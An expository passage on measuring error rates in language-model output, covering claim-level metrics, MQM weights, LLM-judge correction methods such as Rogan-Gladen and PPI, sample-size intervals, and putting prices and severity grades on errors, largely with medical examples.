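*HalluLens* (2025) gives an example of this effect, in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. An answer with 93 supported claims out of 103 would get almost the same two scores, so changing K alone can move a model's score from excellent to mediocre.

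Researchers choose K in different ways. SAFE bases it on the lengths that people prefer. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower K for the same answers. With either median, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses, so they fixed K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general instructions.

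F1@K also measures only the quantity of correct claims. The laptop reply could reach any K with true statements about the courier, the warranty and the shop's opening hours, and its recall would be perfect even if it never mentioned erasing the disk. F1@K helps stop very short answers from winning a comparison, but it doesn't detect omissions.

### Marked passages and severity

Some faults, such as clumsy style or broken grammar, aren't false claims. Translation researchers can score them with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of European research projects in the 2010s. A translator highlights each faulty passage and records the error's type and severity. Each severity has a weight, and the penalty is the sum of the weights for all the errors.

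Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted the framework for general machine translation and used these weights for each segment, which is usually a sentence:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark (a matter of taste) | 0 |

A sentence with a wrong dose, an awkward phrase and the wrong style of quotation mark would score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. The translators marked at most five errors in a segment, choosing the worst, so no segment can score above 25.

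Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error after testing values from 1 to 10 (the MQM standard recommends 10) and checking how stable the ranking of translation systems was under each. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. It is therefore a good weight for ranking systems, but it doesn't mean that a wrong dose does five times as much harm as an awkward phrase, so harm in money needs a separate estimate.

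Other researchers use different weights and disagree about which are the original ones. Many versions of MQM have a critical level above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped this level because its meaning depends on context. *LQM* (2026) uses 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical errors, and attributes these values to the original framework. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's suggested weights as 1, 5 and 10.

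This difference in weights can reverse a result. A translation with one critical error gets 10 penalty points under the second set of weights and 25 under the first, while a translation with three major errors gets 15 under both. Of the four sets tested in the 2024 study, weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings, but the rank correlation was still only 0.27. Anyone who reports a weighted score should state the weights and check whether other weights would change the conclusion.

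Longer texts contain more errors, so *LQM* divides the penalty by the number of words, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100, with a minimum of zero. One major and three minor errors in 200 words give a score of 100 × (1 − 8/200) = 96. The same errors in 50 words give 84.

Marking individual errors in translations can change how systems rank. In 2020, raters for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main regular evaluation, scored English–German translations from 0 to 100. They ranked one of the three human translations last out of ten. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in the same texts, all three human translations ranked ahead of every machine system. The human translations averaged penalties of 0.75 to 1.41 per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine system.

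Careful marking is laborious, so researchers have looked for simpler versions. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and a newer protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), as the two de facto standards at WMT. In ESA, the rater marks passages as minor or major errors without sorting them into categories, then uses the marks as a guide to score the translation from 0 to 100. The rater decides how much each error counts, instead of applying fixed weights. A third protocol, RATE, has five levels of severity, separate scores for accuracy and fluency, and an overall score calculated from the severities. All three protocols keep the marks, and *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that this is worth the effort because marked errors show developers what to fix, which a single score can't do.

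Raters can't highlight missing text, so omissions need a special rule. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) has raters mark them on a placeholder word. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) has the rater enter "missing" instead of a position in the text, and also counts additions such as "Here is the translation" as major errors. Marking omissions works well for translations because the source text contains everything the translation should say. A summary is supposed to leave out most of its source, so the evaluator still has to decide which omissions are errors.

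### From claim errors to answer errors

If two claims in a 20-claim answer are false, the claim-level error rate is 10%, but the answer fails any standard that allows no false statements. A company that publishes answers unedited needs to know how many of them contain an error. The total number of errors matters more to an editor who corrects the answers first, and neither count can replace the other without conversion.

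The conversion is simple if errors are independent, meaning that one false claim makes another no more likely. If each claim is false with probability r, an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r at 2% and n at 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The table shows how quickly the answer-level rate grows with length:

| Claim-level rate | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
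|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

The formula can also convert a target error rate for answers into one for claims. If a company wants at most 5% of its 20-claim answers to contain a false claim, no more than about one claim in 390 can be false.

In practice errors cluster, so fewer answers contain one than if errors were independent. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false. Those 40 false claims could be spread across 40 answers, one in each, or they could make up the whole of two answers. A claim-level error rate of 2% can therefore mean an answer-level rate anywhere from 2% to 40%, and assuming independence gives a value near the top of that range.

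Errors in real text can be far from independent. Bouchard and colleagues graded the same answers by claim and by sentence. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Sentences contained about five claims on average, so independent errors would have left only about 20% of them correct. The comparison is rough, because sentences vary in length and the claim figure leaves out subjective statements. Min and colleagues similarly found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. With 4.4 facts per sentence and 58% of facts supported, independence would have produced such a mixture in almost 90% of sentences.

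Errors cluster partly because of the topic. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Errors also cluster because one error leads to others. An answer that gives the wrong founding year for a company will probably get the company's age wrong too. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces research agents' later false claims to the earlier ones they depend on. Such dependence may also partly explain why Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start.

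Because of clustering, an evaluator should measure the answer-level rate directly where possible. If only claim-level data are available, it helps to know m, the average number of false claims in the answers that contain any. The answer-level rate is then

p = n × r / m,

where n is the average number of claims per answer and r is the share of all claims that are false. With 20 claims, a 2% error rate and four false claims in a typical bad answer, p is 10% instead of 33%. This needs no assumption of independence, and a labelled sample of answers is enough to estimate m.

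### Length and padding

Averaging error rates over answers of different lengths can mislead. Suppose one answer has one false claim out of five and another has two out of 45. Their error rates are 20% and 4.4%, which average 12%. If the evaluator pools the claims first, the rate is three out of 50, or 6%. FActScore averages over answers, which gives a claim in a short answer more influence than a claim in a long one. The conversion formula above requires the pooled rate.

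Very short answers can also make precision misleading. FAITH, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, produced a model that often replied with a single word. Its biographies had the highest precision of the six models, at 37%, but they averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, and recall at K = 20 was 2%. On general instructions, many of its answers contained no checkable claims at all. Counting those answers as zero gave a precision of 10%, while leaving them out gave 78%.

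Padding can improve a long answer's score. Adding 20 true but obvious statements to the answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 lowers the claim-level error rate from 10% to 5% and raises F1@30 from 0.72 to 0.97. Both false claims are still there, so the answer still fails as a whole, and the reader has to read twice as much to find them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography which repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily reached a precision of over 80%. Their remedy, a filter called Core, weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial facts about the subject. It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, so ten versions of the same obvious fact add almost nothing to the total.

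Models also add irrelevant material without being asked. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the biographies from every model that wrote at length. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. The true drop is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals. SAFE's relevance check has the same weakness, and Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because it removed checkable claims. An evaluator therefore has to count some padding or discard some legitimate claims.

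Padding an answer to raise its score is much harder with a list of scoring points, since a statement that covers no point earns no credit. But a false statement carries no penalty unless it contradicts a point on the list. If the laptop reply invented a $40 return fee and no scoring point mentioned fees, its score would still be 56%. Finding that error requires checking the claims in the reply.

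## Estimating an error rate when the grader makes mistakes

Every error rate for free-form output is an observed rate, the share of answers that a grader called wrong. The grader may be an expert, a non-expert or a judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Any of them will pass some wrong answers and fail some good ones, so the observed rate usually differs from the true one. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the rate, but the correction adds uncertainty and can change which of two models has the lower estimated error rate.

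### How far experts agree

Evaluators usually treat an expert's verdict as the truth, although experts disagree with one another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored the same responses agreed 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on another.

This disagreement limits what a test of a judge can show. Suppose two experts mark answers as right or wrong, and each independently gets 13% of them wrong. They will agree on about 77% of the answers. A judge that was always right would agree with either expert only 87% of the time, so it would seem to be wrong on the other 13%. If three such experts graded every answer and the majority decided, only about 5% of the verdicts would be wrong.

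Raw agreement also overstates how well graders agree when most answers deserve the same grade. Two graders who each randomly mark 90% of answers wrong will agree on 82% of all answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If the two graders agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports high raw agreement but lower chance-corrected agreement between graders for two small models that mostly answered wrongly.

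### What judges get wrong

A judge can agree with experts on one task but not on another. In the physicians' study, Claude agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other on the two sets of cases above (82% and 91%). On a third set, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini reached 68%. Agreement can also vary with the language of the answers. In *HealMed* (2026), one judge's scores were within one point of medical experts' scores on a five-point scale for 96% of Thai answers, 89% of Chinese answers and 64% of Japanese answers, though the test used only 15 questions per language. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best one reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

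Judges also struggle with recent research-level work. For *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians sorted proofs into correct, partial and seriously flawed. Three current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, agreed with them on 66% of written proofs and 54% of the accompanying code. Always giving the most common verdict on the code would have done equally well. When the models had summaries and lists of possible faults to work from, agreement on code rose to 63%. On written proofs, the share of verdicts that wrongly accepted a proof as correct fell from 7.1% to 4.9%, but the share that were too strict rose from 13.9% to 18.0%. A single agreement figure would not show that one kind of mistake became less common while the other became more common.

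Some mistakes follow a pattern. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists known preferences for longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that judges rely on surface overlap with the reference answer and often miss errors outside it. Weaker judges also tend to be lenient. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), they recognised correct answers almost as well as stronger judges did but missed many more of the wrong ones.

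### When the judge shares the model's blind spots

The hardest mistakes for a judge to detect are those it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

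Some models' answers then served as the key for grading the others. A model used this way accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially those from the same company as the grading model. It made stronger models look less accurate than they were, because the grading model marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

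Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. Replacing some of the language models with a different type of automatic grader may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across the two types. Human labels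 are the most direct way to find out what a panel misses.

### RAND's test of autograders

A better-designed judge should make fewer mistakes, but a more elaborate design isn't necessarily better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared several designs for autograders, by which it means judges that score each answer on a scale. It tested five models on four collections of work that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA.

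The simplest design put the whole scoring guide, or rubric, into one prompt. In the other designs, a model rewrote the rubric, the grader worked from separate criteria, or a program searched for a better prompt. The criteria came in two versions, one for subjective tasks and one for tasks with a checklist, which makes five methods in all. The measure of error is the average distance from the experts' score as a fraction of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

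| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Rubric split into criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Prompt found by search | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric had the lowest error, or close to it, on every task. Splitting the rubric into criteria helped smaller models on the biology answers, perhaps because they have trouble applying many criteria at once. The search probably failed because it tuned the prompt to artificial examples that didn't resemble the real answers.

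With the single rubric, the autograder graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19. A non-expert took five hours and cost $300, or about $80 at crowdwork platform rates. The autograder's error was about 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on the essays, and their errors were statistically indistinguishable on the biology answers. RAND had only three non-experts per task, and the costs exclude the expert scores needed to validate the grader. The models are now old, so the exact errors matter less than the finding that added complexity often made grading worse.

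An average distance of 0.134 is roughly two thirds of a grade on the essays' six-point scale. It doesn't show how many failing essays the autograder would pass or how many good ones it would fail, and estimating an error rate requires both figures.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. It requires two quantities:

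- Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags. This is the detection rate, d.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge clears. This is 1 − f, where f is the false alarm rate.

Lee and colleagues count correct answers as the positive class, so the two names are swapped in their paper. An evaluator estimates both quantities from a calibration set, a sample of answers that the judge and human graders have both graded. Below, "true" therefore means the grade those human graders would give.

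The judge flags two groups of answers: the wrong ones it catches and the good ones it wrongly rejects. If p is the true error rate, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

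Suppose a judge flags 18% of a company's answers, and that it catches 80% of bad answers and clears 90% of good ones. The corrected error rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.70, or about 11%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 114 are bad, and the judge flags 91 of them. It also flags 89 of the 886 good ones, for a total of 180. The correction fixes the estimated error rate but doesn't identify which flags are false, which is a serious problem when a judge screens answers before use.

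With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true error rate is below 33% and too low when it is above. Raw rates also understate differences between models. If one model's true error rate is 10 points higher than another's, their raw rates under this judge will differ by only 7 points.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It measures how much more often the judge flags a bad answer than a good one. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 1.4 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.7, and 10 points when J is 0.1. When J is zero, the judge flags good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the error rate.

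The corrected rate can also fall below zero. If the judge in the example flagged only 6% of a new batch, the formula would give about −6%, because a judge with 90% specificity is expected to flag 10% of outputs even when none contain errors. This can happen by chance or because the estimate of specificity is poor. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which is reasonable there because the specificity rests on 94 labelled cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were negative. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

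The correction can also fail without such a warning, which is more dangerous. It assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on a new model's answers as it did on the calibration set. Suppose the company switches to a model from the same family as the judge, and the judge now catches only 50% of bad answers because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model. If the new model's true error rate is 20%, the judge flags 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 18% of its answers. This is the same percentage as before, so the old calibration again gives an estimate of 11%, and the company doesn't see that errors have risen by three quarters.

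*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With a separate calibration for each model, the interval no longer excluded the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

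Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and the difference in J between the models. If J is low or differs a lot between models, the evaluator should weaken the claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. Checking whether the judge behaves the same way on a new model requires new human labels, so an evaluator who follows this advice saves much less labelling by reusing a calibration set.

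### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

If the evaluator needs new labels anyway, prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them more efficiently. It measures the difference between the judge's rate and the experts' rate on a small random sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on everything else.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers alone and flags 18% of them. Experts and the judge both grade another 200. The experts find 25 errors (12.5%) and the judge flags 38 answers (19%), so the judge's rate is 6.5 points too high. The estimate is

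18% − (19% − 12.5%) = 11.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also set out a tuned version, PPI++, which starts from the experts' rate and adds part of the judge's information:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 200).

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The variance here is smallest when λ is about 0.4, so the estimate is 12.5% + 0.4 × (18% − 19%) = 12.1%.

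The variance formulas in the paper make it possible to compare the methods on the running example, with a true error rate of 11.4%:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Experts' 200 labels alone | ±4.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.1 points |
| PPI | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge are less precise than using the expert labels alone. PPI++ is more precise, with the same margin of error as about 280 expert labels would give without the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough data, PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in general.

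Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen method gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity makes the method better only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, and a judge below about 85% on both never makes it better. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was good enough, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

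The gain from PPI++ depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the experts'. Arawjo recommends it when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.34. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If the preferences were evenly split, its squared correlation would be about 0.13. The researchers therefore tried to select the comparisons on which the judge was likely to agree with people.

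PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. If the evaluator labels the answers that customers complained about, the estimate will be biased. Extensions such as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) let earlier results guide which comparisons people label next, but they need a suitable design from the start. Lee and colleagues object that PPI fails when the labelled batch has a different error rate from the rest, whereas Rogan-Gladen still works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. That is true, but it is possible to ensure that a sample is random, while nobody can ensure that a judge behaves the same way on a new model. A fresh random sample with PPI++ is therefore safer for most purposes.

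These corrections are still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and ran ordinary significance tests on the raw judge scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge also applies its biases consistently, so a small bias looks like a real difference. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% report any statistics.

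### How many answers to grade

Even with a perfect grader, an error rate estimated from a sample is uncertain. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) had a judge check 40 model-written answers to students who wanted to study abroad. The judge found a clear factual error in 11, or 27.5%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples, runs from 16% to 43%.

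Hosen used the Wilson interval, which Arawjo also recommends for small samples of right-or-wrong verdicts. For k errors in n answers, with z = 1.96, it is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

For 11 errors in 40 answers, this gives 29.5% ± 13.4 points. The interval accounts only for sampling variation, not for mistakes by the judge, whose verdicts nobody checked, or for a different definition of error. When Hosen also counted less certain errors, the total rose to 16 out of 40, with an interval from 26% to 55%.

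The error rate can be above zero even when a grader finds no errors in a sample. If 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if a grader that catches every error finds none in n answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the grader catches only half of all errors, the limit doubles, so finding none in 300 answers would still allow a rate of about 2%.

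The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a precise estimate requires many graded answers. At an error rate of 10%, 100 answers give a margin of about 6 points, 400 give 3 points, and 1,600 give 1.5 points. These figures assume that the graded items are independent. Because errors cluster within answers, 300 claims from 15 answers contain less information than 300 claims from 300 answers. An evaluator who counts claims should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole answers, much as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers instead of individual pairs of review comments.

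## Putting a price on an error

An error rate of 11% might be tolerable in a chatbot that suggests films but disastrous in one that suggests drug doses. To weigh errors against the other costs of using a model, an organisation has to estimate what each error costs. If it can't justify a monetary estimate of the harm, it can instead grade errors by severity and limit how often the severe ones occur.

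### Prices as points of indifference

Zellinger and Thomson score each query with a reward:

reward = −(generation cost + price of latency × latency + price of error × E + price of abstention × A)

E is 1 if the model makes an error, A is 1 if it abstains, and each is 0 otherwise. Latency is the time the user waits. Every term is a cost in dollars, so the model with the highest average reward is the one with the lowest average cost.

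Each price is the amount of money that would exactly compensate the organisation deploying the model for worse performance. If a company would be equally content with a correct reply or a wrong reply plus $20, its price of error is $20. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a hospital using a model to write medical notes might have a price of error above $100 and a price of latency of $1 a minute. An online shop might lose only $1 for each error its search engine makes, but every extra tenth of a second of delay would drive customers away.

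They also define the price of an error as the most the organisation would pay to avoid it. For small losses, this is about the same as the least the organisation would accept to allow the error, but for very large losses the two amounts can differ widely. For example, a clinic can't pay more than it owns to prevent a patient's death, but it might refuse any sum to allow one.

Suppose a reply costs $0.02 to generate, the wait costs $0.10, an error costs $20, and an abstention costs $4 because an employee has to answer instead. The model from the earlier abstention example, with 60 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 15 abstentions, then costs

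$0.02 + $0.10 + 0.25 × $20 + 0.15 × $4 = $5.72 per question.

A more cautious model that answers 50 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 costs $3.72. It is the better choice at these prices, although it gives fewer correct answers.

### Estimating the price from malpractice suits

Zellinger and Thomson use medical diagnosis to show how an organisation might estimate its price of error. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a malpractice suit, that two thirds of suits arise from real errors, and that a suit costs $500,000. A million diagnoses then contain 10,000 errors and lead to ten suits. About 6.7 of those suits arise from errors, and they cost $3.33 million in total, or $333 per error. Zellinger and Thomson introduce the estimate as "about $1,000" and later use a range of $100 to $1,000.

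The estimate overstates payouts because the $500,000 is a rounded average for claims that ended in payment, while the one in 100,000 counts all claims. In *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006), the source of the payout figure, physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims. Of the claims for injuries due to error, 73% led to compensation, averaging about $520,000. Allowing for the unpaid claims lowers the estimate from $333 to about $255. However, the study found that each dollar of compensation came with 54 cents of administrative expenses, such as lawyers and courts. Adding these raises the estimate to about $390.

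Counting only malpractice claims that led to a payment gives a much lower figure. Zellinger and Thomson took the frequency of suits from *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena et al., 2011), which found that 7.4% of physicians faced a claim each year, but only 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. The average payment was about $275,000. Using the 1.6% rate and this average, with the other assumptions unchanged, an error costs about $40 in payouts.

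These estimates depend just as much on the assumed error rate. If 5% of diagnoses were wrong instead of 1%, the same number of suits would be spread over five times as many errors, and each estimate would fall by four fifths.

A bigger problem is that payouts leave out most of the harm to patients. On Zellinger and Thomson's figures, only one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so the estimate gives the other 1,499 a cost of zero. If those errors cost patients an average of $500 in extra appointments and lost work, the estimate per error would rise from $333 to about $830, even without counting pain or death. The malpractice calculation is therefore a poor estimate of what errors cost society, though it gives a rough idea of a hospital's legal exposure.

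### When a better model pays for itself

An organisation often only needs to know whether its price for an error is above the critical price, at which a more accurate model becomes worthwhile. The critical price is the better model's extra cost per answer divided by the reduction in the error rate. If one model costs $0.01 per answer and errs 40% of the time, and another costs $0.07 and errs 10% of the time, the critical price is $0.06 / 0.30 = $0.20. If the better model also takes a minute longer and a minute is worth $1, the critical price rises to $1.06 / 0.30, or about $3.50.

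Zellinger and Thomson measured such prices in 2025 on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with three ordinary ones. Ignoring latency, they report a critical price of $0.01 in the abstract but $0.20 in the results. With latency priced at $10 a minute, they report $10 in the introduction but $100 in the results. Even $0.20 is very low, equal to the cost of five minutes of rework at a wage of $2.40 an hour.

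They also tested cascades, in which a smaller model answers first and a larger one takes over if the smaller model's confidence is low. Using the large model alone was usually better once an error cost more than $0.10, or more than $1,000 with latency priced at $10 a minute. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was better at detecting its own errors. This cascade outperformed the large model alone at error prices up to $10,000. The same Llama model also graded all the answers, which may have inflated its results, although Zellinger and Thomson think the effect is small because the grader had the correct answers.

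They conclude that organisations automating skilled work should usually choose the most capable model, because errors cost far more than computation. The reasoning is sound where errors are expensive, but the thresholds apply to models such as o3 and GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems. An organisation choosing a model today should recalculate them with current prices and error rates from its own tasks.

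### Grading harm by severity

Many harms have no accepted price, so clinical researchers usually sort errors into grades of severity. Even this is uncommon in studies of medical summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the potential harm to patients.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn transcripts of medical consultations into clinical notes. Its 18 experiments used 25 transcripts each and mostly compared different instructions to the model. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for statements that the transcript didn't support, which the paper calls hallucinations. They also checked every sentence of the transcript for relevant information that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if leaving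 it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences | Major | Major per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 84 (44%) | 19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 (17%) | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but a typical note contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that checked only for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors.

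These totals mix good and bad instructions, so they don't describe any one product. Of the two best versions, the first had one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the second had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Finding none in 25 notes is still compatible with a major omission in about 11% of notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the note-writing tool, and that is another reason to want an outside test.

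The team then placed major errors on a grid borrowed from the safety assessment of medical devices. The grid rates each error by its likelihood and its consequence, which ranges from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. This method needs no prices, but its categories are broad. "Medium" likelihood covers anything from 10% to 60%, and "very low" covers everything below 1%, so a fatal error in one note out of 200 gets the same rating as a fatal error in one note out of a million.

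*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades medical advice using 100 cases in which a physician had consulted a specialist, with details altered to protect patients. It lists 4,249 actions that a reply might recommend, each rated from 1 to 9 by three physicians. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe harm, 2 and 8 moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

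In results from 2026, 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. An organisation should therefore compare a model's errors with the harm from the care patients would otherwise get, which may be no specialist advice.

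The percentages are not rates of injury, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when a reply implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might add unprompted. The benchmark's overall score weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. As with the MQM weights, the researchers chose these values to keep rankings stable, not to measure costs.

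Refusing to answer can also do harm. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions from 0 to 4 and dangerous statements from 0 to 3, and gives a complete refusal the worst omission score. It also weights emergencies more heavily than less urgent cases. In Zellinger and Thomson's formula, the price of abstention would be high for a patient with no other source of help.

A severity scale can also simply rate safety. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which experts rated 3.1% of 1,000 pieces of model-written advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. The advice came from cases where the model had raised its most serious alert, so the rates may not hold for its advice in general.

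### Rare disasters

An average can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose two systems each write 10,000 replies. System A makes 500 errors that cost $20 each, and system B makes one error that costs $10,000. Both have an average error cost of $1 per reply.

| Loss per reply | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $1 | $1 |
| 99th percentile | $20 | $0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | $20 | $100 |

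The systems have the same average loss. B looks safer at the 99th percentile, the loss that 99% of replies don't exceed, because its one disastrous reply is above that level. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises percentiles for this reason and recommends the measure in the last row, Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average loss among the worst outcomes, here the worst 100 replies.

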